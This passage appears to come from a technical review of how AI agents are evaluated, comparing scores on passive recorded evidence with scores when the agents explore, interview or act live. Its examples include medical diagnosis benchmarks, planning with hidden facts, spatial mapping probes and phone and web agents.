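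The models' questions became less useful in later rounds. To measure progress, Zhou and colleagues wrote key questions for each murder case and story and checked how many the model could answer from what it had learned. For the number game, they scored how close each guess was. Averaged across models, progress rose by 7.7% between rounds 5 and 10, but by only 2.5% between rounds 20 and 25.

Zhou and colleagues describe their AR-Bench results as a stark divergence between passive and active reasoning. Zhu and colleagues object that the passive and active tasks are different. GPT-4o does well on ordinary reasoning benchmarks and badly on AR-Bench, but AR-Bench's puzzles may be harder. In the number game, 61% of GPT-4o's failures involved misunderstanding the feedback, which is a reasoning error. A proper passive test would give the model a set of guesses and feedback that allows only one number.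 Zhou and colleagues also had several models draw conclusions from the same recorded questions and answers, as in one row of the explorer-by-reasoner grid, and larger models generally did better. But those records were often incomplete, so the results don't show how the models would do with all the necessary evidence.

*When Seeing Is not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the same task under three conditions. The model sees eight pictures and has to identify the one the evaluator has chosen. It gets a full description of the chosen picture, no information about it, or the chance to ask up to ten yes-or-no questions. Average accuracy was about 0.83 with the description and about 0.54 with questions. With no information, it was close to the one in eight expected from guessing.

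The condition without information makes the gap easier to interpret, because it shows how much the missing evidence was worth:

share recovered = (active − no information) / (full information − no information)

Here, the models recovered about 60% of the value of the description by asking questions. In the passive condition, the smallest model scored below 0.5 even with the full description, so better questions could help it only to a limited extent. Large models scored above 0.9 in the passive condition, so most of what they lost in the active condition must have come from having to ask.

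However, the description and the answers are different kinds of evidence. Three perfect yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of eight pictures, so the model can get all the information it needs by asking. But to ask those questions, it first has to find differences between similar pictures, whereas the description names the features for it. The gap therefore includes some difficulty seeing those differences, as well as difficulty choosing questions.

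### Written cases and simulated patients

In medicine, a model can either read a written case (passive) or interview a patient (active). *An Automatic Evaluation Framework for Multi-turn Medical Consultations Capabilities* (2023) compared interviews with an upper bound, where the model got all the medical information, and a lower bound, where it got only the patient's first request.

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, applied a similar design to 2,000 cases. A language model played the patient and answered from the written case. Their framework, CRAFT-MD, also includes a condition in which a model turns the finished conversation into a single paragraph before the diagnosis. These are GPT-4's scores in per cent:

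| What GPT-4 gets | Four answer choices | No answer choices |
|---|---|---|
| Written case | 82.0 | 48.6 |
| Summary of its interview | 66.9 | 27.2 |
| Its interview | 62.7 | 26.4 |
| The patient's first description | 52.0 | 13.3 |

Using the summary as a third log splits GPT-4's gap into two parts. With answer choices, the gap is 19.3 points, of which 15.1 are between the written case and the summary and 4.2 are between the summary and the interview. The first part comes mainly from details missing from the interview, and the second from the evidence being spread over many turns instead of in one block. Without answer choices, the two parts are 21.4 and 0.8 points. By the formula above, GPT-4's questions recovered a little over a third of the value of the missing evidence in both formats.

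Doctors who read 45 of GPT-4's interviews about skin diseases judged that it had taken a complete history in 71% of them. They could name a single most likely diagnosis in only 53%, so GPT-4 often stopped asking questions before even an expert could have been sure.

Asking questions doesn't always help. When given answer choices, the small model Mistral-v2 scored about two points higher from the patient's first description alone than after an interview. According to *BALAR* (2026), models tested on the medical benchmark MediQ also often did worse when prompted to ask questions than when they answered from partial information.

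The written cases in CRAFT-MD contain some evidence that a patient couldn't easily give. In one, a doctor presses on a man's blisters and finds that they don't break under light pressure. The simulated patient answers in everyday language, so it may report such findings less precisely or not at all. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* extends the design with structured access to objective clinical data, and also found lower accuracy in conversation.

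### A closer match with newer models

Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, came closer to making the evidence equal. They divided 1,000 published cases into a script for a simulated patient and a register of examination and test results. In the active condition, the model started with one sentence about the patient and had up to 50 turns to ask questions and request tests. A second program returned only results that the original doctors had recorded. In the passive condition, the model got the entire script and register at once. In a further test, every model diagnosed the cases from interviews that GLM 5.3 Flash had conducted. Scores are the percentage of cases in which the diagnosis was at least partly correct.

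| Model | Full case | Own interview | Gap | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 36.5 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | 25.3 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 24.8 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 36.2 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 34.3 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 34.2 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 44.9 |

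Luna ranks first when given the full case but third when it conducts the interview itself. Every other model improved when given GLM's interviews, and the three weakest gained 19 to 24 points. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that gathering evidence is the main bottleneck. The gains support this, but GLM's interviews also included its written interpretations of the medical images, so the weaker models received some of GLM's reasoning along with its evidence.

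Luna still scored 27.6 points lower with GLM's interviews than with the full case. Some of that gap must come from evidence that GLM never obtained. But the full case also shows every test that the original doctors chose to order, and these choices can be evidence, like those of the informed explorer. Ravenda and colleagues acknowledge that the investigations may point to the diagnosis. For example, an order for a biopsy of a particular organ or a test for a rare antibody is a hint even without the result. An evaluator could reduce the difference by showing the interviewing model the names of all the available tests, without the results.

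The size of the gap also doesn't show how much of the evidence a good interviewer could have obtained in the time allowed, but human scores can help estimate this. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians interviewed simulated patients about 60 difficult cases, with the same 20-turn limit as the models. They diagnosed 48% correctly, nearly twice the models' rate, so the models missed diagnoses that could be made within 20 turns.

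### Facts that only one person knows

In *Hx2Dx*, almost any finding might matter. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the researchers can calculate which facts matter, because the 43 tasks are planning problems that a program can solve exactly or nearly so. For example, an agent might have to schedule two vehicles using outdated records. A simulated operator, modelled on the replies of 19 people, knows that the first vehicle must be back by 10:00 and the second by 10:40. Only the first deadline changes the best plan. The operator answers questions about particular vehicles but not general ones such as "any other constraints?".

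The four models' first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks when they had to ask for the hidden facts, and in 5–28% when they got all of those facts at the start. GPT-6.1 Sol did best in both conditions. GLM-5.3 Flash did worst when it had to ask. It averaged only 0.6 questions per task, so its gap between the two conditions comes mostly from hardly asking.

The facts that make no difference serve as a control. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar ones that didn't. On most of the larger problems, this small preference disappeared. The control also makes the passive condition fairer because the list of hidden facts includes irrelevant ones, so being on the list doesn't mean that a fact matters.

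Tang and colleagues also checked that the active model could reach the evidence. A script that asked about every hidden fact in turn arrived at the best plan in 21 of 22 tasks, which shows that the operator reveals the facts when asked. Unlike the script, an agent has to work out what to ask about, and the operator sends at most 15 messages.

### Which passive conditions match?

| Test | What the passive model gets | Could the active model have reached the same evidence? |
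|---|---|---|
| GSM-Agent | All the relevant documents | Yes, but mixed with irrelevant ones |
| AR-Bench | Different tasks | No basis for comparison |
| Guessing pictures | A full description | Only as yes-or-no answers |
| CRAFT-MD | The written case | Mostly, in a patient's words |
| *Hx2Dx* | The patient's script and every test result | Yes in principle, but without the hint from the full list of tests |
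| Planning with an operator | Every hidden fact | Yes, if it asks about the right things |

*Hx2Dx* and the planning tasks match the evidence most closely, and every model in both has a substantial gap. Mismatched evidence therefore can't fully explain the gaps outside physical space. The planning result is stronger because its passive list reveals less.

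## Which failures become visible once the stages are separated?

When an active-passive gap suggests that a model explores badly, an engineer still has to find out what it does wrong. The model may stop too soon or keep returning to rooms it has already searched. Reasoning can also go wrong in several ways, such as misreading a picture or forgetting what was in it. Each protocol makes some of these mistakes easy to see and hides others.

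### Sorting failures by protocol

Early stopping, repeated looking and unvisited rooms appear only in active runs, because in a passive test the script does the exploring. For example, GPT-5.2's tendency to rush through doors can't affect its score when it is given SCOUT's log.

In both protocols, models misread views, fail to combine them and forget them. These mistakes are easiest to identify when the model is given a complete log, because missing evidence can't be the cause. In an active run, the evaluator first has to check what the model saw. A reasoning mistake can also look like careless exploration, as when an agent skips an unsearched room because it mistakes it for one it has already searched.

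Evaluators use belief probes to distinguish misreading from forgetting, which neither protocol's final score can do. These probes are questions, asked during or after exploration, that make the model write down what it currently believes. If the model places the lamp correctly just after seeing it but incorrectly ten steps later, it read the view correctly and lost the information afterwards.

| Failure | Protocol that shows it | Protocol that hides it |
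|---|---|---|
| Stopping too early | Active run with a record of coverage | Passive run, because the script decides when to stop |
| Looking at the same places again | Active run | Passive run |
| Leaving rooms unvisited | Active run | Passive run with a thorough script |
| Taking a known room for a new one | Active run in which the model lists the rooms | Active run without probes, where it looks like early stopping |
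| Misreading a view | Passive run with a probe after each view | Active run without probes, because the agent may have missed the view |
| Failing to combine views | Passive run on a complete log | Active run that missed some of the views |
| Forgetting | Repeated probes on one log | Either protocol with questions only at the end |
| Keeping an outdated belief | Scripted second look at what has changed | Free second look, because the agent may miss the change |
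| Trusting a room's name over its contents | Fixed record with the names swapped | Any run in which the names match the contents |
| Using a correct map badly | Test with the true map supplied | Both protocols, because the model's own map may be wrong |

### The map probe in Theory of Space

Zhang and colleagues ask the model for two maps at each step. The local map contains only the objects in view, placed relative to where the model is standing. The global map contains every object it has seen so far, placed relative to the starting point. They calculate several scores from these maps:

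- Perception compares the local map with the true layout, counting only objects that have just come into view for the first time.
- Stability covers objects the model has seen before. At each later step, an object scores 1 if the model's estimate is no worse than at the previous step, and 0 if it is worse.
- Self-tracking compares the model's idea of its own position and facing with the truth.
- Final correctness is the accuracy of the last global map, averaged over the objects' positions, the directions between them and the way they face.

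| Score (%) | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, facing | 33.5 | 43.8 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Perception, position | 72.4 | 68.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Stability, facing | 65.4 | 61.8 | 96.7 | 90.8 |
| Stability, position | 56.4 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Self-tracking, facing | 93.3 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| Self-tracking, position | 64.7 | 73.9 | 86.7 | 85.2 |
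| Final map, facing | 20.2 | 32.2 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Final map, position | 42.0 | 62.5 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Final map, overall | 32.2 | 52.1 | 80.0 | 81.4 |

The clearest result is that GPT-5.2 identifies which way an object faces in images only slightly more often than chance, which is about 25% with four possible directions. Both models are almost always right when given text that states the direction. The problem with images therefore starts in perception, before the model has to remember or combine anything.

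Zhang and colleagues also conclude that beliefs decay, meaning that models overwrite things they had read correctly. GPT-5.2's accuracy on positions in images is 72.4% for newly seen objects but only 42.0% in the final map. Decay may explain part of that drop, but the two scores measure different things. The final position score is

(*K* / *N*) × e^(−RMSE / *L*)

*K* is the number of objects on the model's map, *N* is the number in the scene, RMSE is the typical position error, and *L* is the objects' typical distance from the starting point. A model that lists all 12 objects with a typical error of half of *L* scores 61%. If it never found three of them and places the other nine just as accurately, it scores 45% without having forgotten anything. GPT-5.2 often leaves rooms half explored, so missed objects probably account for some of its drop. Gemini, which explores more thoroughly, drops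 by only six points.

The stability scores are also hard to interpret. If a model estimated every position afresh at each step, equally well each time, its estimates would still get worse about half the time by chance. GPT-5.2's 56.4% shows that the positions it writes down keep changing, but either steady decay or random variation could produce that number. Comparing each object's first estimate with its last would distinguish the two.

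Zhang and colleagues say that self-tracking is not a primary bottleneck, but the abstract of *What Lies Beyond the View?*, which describes the same framework, lists errors in tracking the agent's own movement among the common failures. The scores are consistent with both claims. Models nearly always identify the direction they are facing correctly, which only requires adding up their turns, but they are much less accurate about their position, especially in images. The Goto action takes the agent to an object, so a model that has misjudged the object's position will also misjudge its own when it arrives. Some of these errors may therefore begin as errors of perception.

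A separate probe gives the model an empty plan of the scene with some marked points and asks it to pick the ones it has not yet observed. Gemini scores 70.2 with images and 79.2 with text, while GPT-5.2 scores 53.7 and 64.5. GPT-5.2's lower scores may help explain why it explores less thoroughly, since a model that mistakes an unobserved corner for an observed one has no reason to look there.

### Did the models explore freely during the probes?

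Zhang and colleagues apparently probed the map while the agent was still exploring. They use the phrase "during exploration" on their project page, and their paper describes a cycle in which the agent acts, observes and then writes its map. They report no probe scores for SCOUT's or STRATEGIST's logs.

Differences in how the models explore don't affect the perception scores much, because those scores cover only what has just come into view, although an agent that looks from far away makes its own task harder. They affect the final map more, since each model maps whatever it happened to find. Probing every model on the same scripted log would give them all the same objects to remember for the same number of steps.

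### How good a guide is the written map?

Zhang and colleagues checked the probe in three ways. First, they gave the models the true map and asked the usual questions. Both models scored about 95% in both worlds, so the map format contains nearly everything the questions require, and the models can use a correct map.

That result also divides the lost points further. The scores for free exploration, the scripted log and the true map give these approximate losses:

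| | Lost by exploring | Lost between the log and a correct map | Lost even with the true map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, images | 11 | 38 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 3 | 35 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, text | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 5 | 9 | 5 |

With STRATEGIST's text log, GPT-5.2 does almost as well as with the true map. With images, by far the largest loss in performance comes between receiving the pictures and having a correct layout. This breakdown is approximate, because a list of exact coordinates may also make the questions easier in ways that a perfect reading of the log would not.

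In the second check, the models did slightly worse when they wrote their own map before answering than when they answered directly. Zhang and colleagues infer that a model's internal belief is richer than the map it writes. It's also possible that the model doesn't use a complete map. To say where the chair is relative to the lamp, it may need only one view that contains both, whereas to write a map it must give coordinates for every object, and it may then rely on its own errors. On either explanation, a model that writes a wrong entry on its map might still answer the corresponding question correctly.

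When five separately written maps are averaged for each sample, the accuracy of the map correlates with the accuracy of the answers at 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini in text, and at 0.57 and 0.65 in images. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share between 17% and 42% of their variation. Some of that overlap probably reflects exploration, because an agent that misses a room will have both a worse map and worse answers. The written map is useful evidence of what went wrong over many runs, but weak evidence of what caused a single mistake.

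### Failing to update or failing to see?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models revise their beliefs. After a model had explored, they secretly moved or turned four objects. The model kept its full history, explored again and had to say what had changed.

They call the tendency to keep an old belief "belief inertia". For an object that has moved, the measure checks whether the model's remaining error points back toward the old position:

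*s* = cos θ × e^(−*d*² / 2σ²)

θ is the angle between two directions, both starting from the object's true new position. One leads to where the model now places the object, and the other to where it placed the object before. *d* is how far the model has moved its estimate, and σ is its typical error on objects that stayed put. Suppose a chair moves four squares east, σ is two squares, and the model had the old position exactly right. If the model shifts its estimate by only one square, its remaining error points straight back to the old position and the score is 0.88. If it shifts by three squares, the score falls to 0.32. If it overshoots by one square, the error points away from the old position and the score is −0.04. Errors with no particular direction would average about zero.

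The measure for an object that has turned is 1 if the model reports the same facing direction as before and 0 otherwise. The table gives both measures as percentages. The identification scores are F1 scores, which fall when the model misses changes and when it reports changes that didn't happen.

| | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
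| Turned objects identified | 14.3 | 23.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Moved objects identified | 68.0 | 82.5 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| New facing correct | 16.7 | 30.3 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| Inertia, facing | 68.9 | 51.1 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Inertia, position | 34.7 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 5.7 |

(The project page describes a high inertia score as the good outcome, but its own table marks lower scores as better, which is what the formulas imply.)

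The 68.9% may not mean, as the Stanford AI Lab's account says, that agents often fail to overwrite their memory "despite directly observing objects in new locations". The figure is about which way objects face, and GPT-5.2 can hardly read that from a picture. It got the facing right for only 33.5% of newly seen objects, about which it had no old belief to hold on to. If it can't tell which way a chair faces, a second look gives it little reason to change its answer, so keeping the old one is sensible. A model that habitually reports the same facing for most objects would also score high without remembering anything.

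GPT-5.2 repeated its old answer 68.9% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. A repeated answer can be right if the model was wrong at first and the object then turned to match its mistake. But GPT-5.2 got only 16.7% of the new facings right, so if both figures cover the same objects, at least 52 of the 68.9 percentage points are repeated wrong answers. The measure doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 saw the new facing and ignored it or never saw it.

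The text results suggest that GPT-5.2's failure is one of perception. When the description states the new facing direction, the model repeats the old one only 5.5% of the time, so it has no general difficulty replacing an old belief.

The evidence of inertia is stronger for positions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini are about equally good at judging the positions of new objects in images, yet GPT-5.2's inertia is more than twice as high. GPT-5.2 also spent 6.2 of its 13.1 steps exploring after the last changed object came into view, so it usually had the chance to notice the changes. But the agents chose their own views the second time, so GPT-5.2 may have seen the moved objects from worse angles.

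A scripted second look would largely separate failures to see from failures to update. Every model would get the same new views of the changed objects, and the evaluator would ask which way each object faces twice, once with only the new view and once with the earlier history as well. A model that answers wrongly from the new view alone has failed to see, while one that answers correctly from the view alone but reverts to the old answer when given the history has failed to update. Suppose a model can read the new direction of 34 out of 100 objects from the views alone. If it still gets 31 of those 34 right with its history, inertia (keeping the old answer) is a minor problem. If it gets only ten right, inertia is serious, regardless of how it does on the other 66 objects.

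### Objects never written down and objects forgotten

*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon et al., 2026) follows agents through four stages in a benchmark called EMRD. A simulated robot enters a building during an evacuation alarm and has to explore every room, map the objects and choose the safest room for people to gather in. The study tested 11 models in 16 homes, offices, clinics and schools, for a total of 5,552 episodes.

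EMRD has no passive protocol because the agent always chooses how to explore. EMRD separates the stages by scoring each one only on what the previous stage made possible. For instance, the map score covers only objects the agent saw, and the main decision score compares only rooms it entered.

Each model explored under two conditions, with and without notes. With notes, a program stored the map, and the model saw only that map, its last three steps and the current image. Without notes, the model kept its full history of images and had to write out the whole map every ten steps and at the end. La Malfa and colleagues asked for these maps in a copy of the conversation and deleted the copy afterward, so the model couldn't use an old map as notes.

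The table gives percentages with and without notes, in that order. The last row averages the seven open-weight models that ran in both conditions.

| Model | Rooms entered | Objects seen | Runs stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98 / 100 | 80 / 81 | 6 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 / 95 | 57 / 78 | 74 / 21 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70 / 93 | 59 / 76 | 74 / 10 |
| Open-weight models | 51 / 57 | 38 / 42 | 57 / 48 |

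These scores don't show the models at their best, because La Malfa and colleagues saved money by turning off reasoning for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and setting it to low for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini may therefore have led partly because it was the only one of the three allowed to reason.

The step limit doesn't explain the unvisited rooms, because a simple program that knew the layout could see at least 95.8% of the objects within that limit. The models missed rooms in different ways. With notes, Qwen3-VL 235B stopped early in 96% of its runs, while Mistral Small 24B did so in only 1%. Telling an agent to keep going might help Qwen but wouldn't help Mistral, which used almost all its steps and still entered only 41% of the rooms.

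Claude and GPT-6 Sol stopped early far more often with notes, and many of these early stops probably happened because the agent failed to recognise a room it had already listed. The prompt gives the number of rooms, so an agent that counts one room twice will conclude too soon that it has finished. The buildings have five rooms on average. With notes, Claude missed about 1.3 rooms per building and listed about 1.1 rooms a second time under another name, while GPT-6 Sol missed about 1.5 and had 1.3 duplicates. Without notes, when they could look back at earlier images, both had almost no duplicates and entered more than 90% of the rooms.

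For the next two stages, La Malfa and colleagues compared three percentages of the objects each agent had seen:

| Model | On the final map, with notes | On any map, without notes | On the final map, without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 90 | 91 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77 | 55 | 43 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64 | 70 | 59 |
| Open-weight models | 56 | 41 | 29 |

The share of observed objects that appear in the open-weight models' final maps is 27 percentage points lower without notes than with them. La Malfa and colleagues attribute 15 of those points to objects the models never wrote down and 12 to objects they wrote down and later dropped. The same calculation for Claude gives 22 and 12 points. GPT-6 Sol wrote down at least as many objects without notes as with them, but lost 11 points from objects it later dropped.

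The boundary between the two kinds of loss depends on how often the researchers asked for a map. If a model saw a kettle at step two and had forgotten it by the first map question at step ten, the kettle counts as never written down. An object missing from a map may also not have been forgotten. With notes, the model adds a few lines at a time, but without them it has to list everything in one answer, and some buildings contain about 200 objects. Claude's maps without notes are short but accurate, with 92% of the entries correct, so it may have left out objects that it could still have recalled. A direct question, such as whether there was a kettle in the staff room, would show whether Claude could still recall a missing object.

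Looking at one stage alone can also give the wrong idea of how useful notes are. With notes, GPT-6 Sol mapped a larger share of what it saw, but it saw less of the building. Multiplying the averages suggests that its final map contained about 38% of all the objects when it had notes and 45% when it didn't.

Tests in darkness and smoke check whether the stage scores measure different things. In strong darkness, the share of seen objects that reached the map fell by about 30 points, while the share of objects seen fell by only 7 to 12. Dense smoke mainly reduced the share of objects seen, by 25 points for the open-weight models and 39 for the other three.

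### Choosing a room

In the last stage, a choice counts as sound if no other room the agent entered is at least as good on all four criteria (hazards, access, space and not being a corridor) and better on at least one. With notes, the open-weight models made a sound choice 75% of the time and the three proprietary models 64%. But the open-weight models had entered fewer rooms, which makes a sound choice easier, so without a baseline their poor exploration could be mistaken for good judgement. Picking at random among the rooms entered would have given a sound choice 66% of the time for the open-weight models and 49% for the proprietary models, so the proprietary models beat chance by more.

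La Malfa and colleagues then took the record of each finished run with notes and asked for the final decision again. In one version, they swapped the chosen room's name with another room's, so that a living room became a "bedroom" while its objects stayed the same. The open-weight models switched to the room that now had the chosen room's name in 33% of cases, compared with 9% when nothing had changed. For the proprietary models, the figures were 22% and 5%, but Gemini 4 Argon showed no effect. Because the rest of the record was the same, exploration can't explain the difference.

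The swap also changed the names in the agent's own recent reasoning, so some models may have followed their earlier plan rather than an assumption about what a living room is like.

### Placing objects in three dimensions

Stronger models also have trouble turning what they see into an accurate map. In *SpatialScout* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), agents moved a camera through 80 indoor scenes and submitted the coordinates of 35 or 40 named objects in each. They always knew the camera's exact position and had a tool that calculated a point's location once they had marked it in two or more images. They could make up to 100 model calls and take up to 100 images.

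The score is the overlap between an object's true bounding box and the same box centred on the agent's estimate. Shifting a box sideways by a third of its width reduces the overlap to 50%, and an overlap above 90% allows a shift of only about 5%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average of 41.7%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.2%. These averages count objects the agent didn't submit as zero. Excluding them raises Opus's average to 46.7% and Astra's to about 41%, so most of the shortfall comes from imprecise positions.

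Taking more images didn't guarantee more accurate position estimates. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 40 images per scene and Astra took 32, but DeepSeek's median error was 68 centimetres, compared with 7 for Astra. DeepSeek had more trouble marking the same point in different images.

SpatialScout also examined 40 runs by four models and judged 34 unsuccessful. In 26 of these, the agent left too many objects off its map, and in 13 it stopped early with at least ten rounds left. In 21, at least one position was badly wrong even though the tool's calculation looked consistent, probably because the agent had matched the wrong points or misjudged the object's centre. Since 26 and 21 add up to more than 34, at least 13 runs had both missing objects and a badly wrong position, and fixing only one problem would have left the other.

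## Does a good score on recorded observations predict how an agent does when free?

A good passive score doesn't guarantee a good active one. In the text version of Theory of Space, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro when both read STRATEGIST's logs but lost when each explored on its own. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from agents that operate phones and websites, because researchers have scored many of them both on recordings and live.

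In Theory of Space, the model reads a finished log and is then tested on its beliefs about the rooms. These recorded tests of phone agents usually stop at every step and have the model propose the next action. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The model receives a history rebuilt from the recording and proposes an action, which the evaluator compares with the recorded one. The test then moves on to the next recorded screen, whatever the model proposed.

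In the flat with the missing lamp, the tester asks a belief question after the tour, such as where the lamp is. To score the next action, the tester would instead stop the tour in the hall and ask which door to open. This tests part of the explorer's job that the belief question leaves out. But if the person who made the recording went into the study first, a model that picks the bedroom loses the point, even if both choices were sensible. The model also never has to deal with the results of a bad choice, because the recording continues from the study whichever door the model picks.

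### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much those missing consequences can matter for programs that learn by copying an expert, for example to steer a car in a racing game. Such a program may nearly always choose correctly in situations the expert encountered. But after one mistake, it may face a situation the expert never encountered, where it is much more likely to make another.

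Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

*J*(π) is the program's expected total cost over *T* steps, and *J*(π\*) is the expert's. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is how often the program chooses differently from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters.

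Suppose ε is 1% and a task has 20 steps. On the recording, the program makes 0.2 errors per task on average. If errors are equally likely at every step, and the program loses every step from its first error on, it loses an average of 2.0 steps per task when it acts for itself. With 40 steps, it makes 0.4 errors on the recording and loses 7.2 steps live. Doubling the length doubles the recorded errors but makes the live loss 3.7 times as large.

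The formula allows an even bigger loss, of 4 steps in a 20-step task, if all the errors fall on the first step. The program then gets the first step wrong in 20% of runs, which still averages 1% per step, and loses all 20 steps in each of those runs.

This is a worst case, because it allows for any behavior once the program has left the path. The loss is smaller if mistakes can be undone. Ross and colleagues show that it is at most *uT*ε if one wrong action adds no more than *u* to the loss when the expert takes over afterwards. With *u* at 3 and the other numbers unchanged, the limit for a 20-step task is 0.6. However, ε here is the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into, which a recording of the expert can't measure.

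An agent exploring a flat can usually walk back out of the wrong room, so most of its mistakes add only a few steps. Ending the search too early is worse, because the agent can't correct it afterwards. A phone agent that sends a message to the wrong person can't take it back either.

For training, Ross and colleagues' remedy is to let the program act, ask what the expert would have done in the situations the program reached, and add those answers to the training data. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) gives a related result for phone agents. Further training on stored runs, where the phone never carried out the model's actions, brought no improvement, while the same training method on real phones raised the success rate to 82.0%.

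### The same agents on recordings and live

In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored a range of models on both recorded and live tests. The recorded tests come from two older collections, one of phone use and one of web use, in which they had corrected labelling errors. The live tests are AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites. The recorded columns give the percentage of steps where the model's action matched the recording, and the live columns give the percentage of tasks completed. A second model located buttons on the screen for the GPT models.

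| Model | Phone, recorded | Phone, live | Web, recorded | Web, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3 | 42.6 | 50.5 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 48.7 | 47.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 37.4 | 40.1 | 29.7 |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3 | 25.2 | 42.7 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 42.6 | 36.2 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.0 | 29.6 | 44.9 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.5 | 7.8 | 32.5 | 15.8 |

Recorded scores predict the overall ranking of models fairly well. For the 17 models with both recorded and live phone scores, the rank correlation is about 0.79. But recorded scores can be badly wrong about a particular pair. GUI-Libra-3B and GPT-4o score the same on recorded phone steps, yet GPT-4o completes 17 percentage points more of the live tasks, a difference of nearly three standard errors. On web tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 9 points higher than GPT-4o on recorded observations but 11 points lower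 live.

GUI-Libra-3B may have gotten this result because some of its training data came from the same two collections as the recorded tests. It may have learned how the people recorded in those collections use a phone, which would raise its score on the recorded tests without helping it complete more tasks.

Step scores and task scores measure different things, so a lower live score doesn't mean that an agent got worse. GPT-5 matched 61.3% of the recorded steps and completed 48.7% of the live tasks. If completing a task required matching five steps in a row, and each match were independent, it would succeed only 9% of the time. The recorded and live tasks differ, but many of its "wrong" steps were probably valid alternatives or mistakes that an agent can recover from.

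Yang and colleagues prove a formula that takes account of valid alternatives:

live success ≥ 1 − *H* × *C* × (1 − *M* − η)

*H* is the number of steps, *M* is the recorded score, and η is how often the agent picks a valid action that differs from the recorded one. *C* measures how unevenly the recordings cover the agent's situations. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often the agent is in a situation at that step to how often the situation appears in the recordings as a whole. The formula assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action and that the agent never reaches a situation missing from the recordings.

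Suppose an agent takes the recorded action 90% of the time, takes a valid alternative 9% of the time, and is wrong 1% of the time. Over ten steps, the formula guarantees at least 90% success if *C* is 1, but guarantees nothing if *C* is 10. *C* can easily be that large. If every ten-step task begins on the home screen and never returns to it, that screen makes up a tenth of the recorded screens. But the agent is always on it at step one, so *C* is at least 10. The formula is therefore of little use for predicting a live score, though it does show that unfamiliar situations and valid actions that get no credit weaken the connection between recorded and live scores.

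Yang and colleagues also compared recorded and live phone scores for versions of their models saved during training. The correlation was 0.89 when a penalty kept the model close to its starting point, and 0.63 without the penalty. This fits the theory, because a model that drifts further from the recordings will get into less familiar situations. But the reported p-values imply only about 14 versions in each group, so the difference could be due to chance.

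A change to a model can also affect its live score more than its recorded score. Training and running GUI-Libra-3B without written reasoning lowered its recorded phone score from 55.8 to 48.7, but cut its live score by more than half, from 25.2 to 12.2. An evaluator with only the recorded score would have underestimated how much the reasoning helped in live use.

### A drop between two live tests

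A live test can also overstate an agent's ability if its tasks are easy. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compares two live tests and reports that web agents do much worse than earlier results had suggested. Some agents had reportedly completed close to 90% of the tasks in WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark. In the paper's tests on its own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, the best agent completed 61%. The paper also reports that a simple program that searches Google and opens a result could solve 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

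They say that saved copies of websites force agents to follow the annotated route. Recordings also go out of date. Of 650 tasks they sampled from Mind2Web, the recorded collection theirs builds on, 47% no longer worked or had an outdated route. The older *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) did compare recorded with live tests. It found a significant discrepancy and attributed it largely to the fact that different plans can complete the same task.

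### Recordings that allow more than one route

The recorded test in *OpenCUA* (2025) gives credit for some of these other plans by accepting several actions at each step. Its scores correlate strongly with live success when agents have at most 15 steps. The limit matters because an agent with more steps has more chances to correct its mistakes, which the recorded test doesn't measure.

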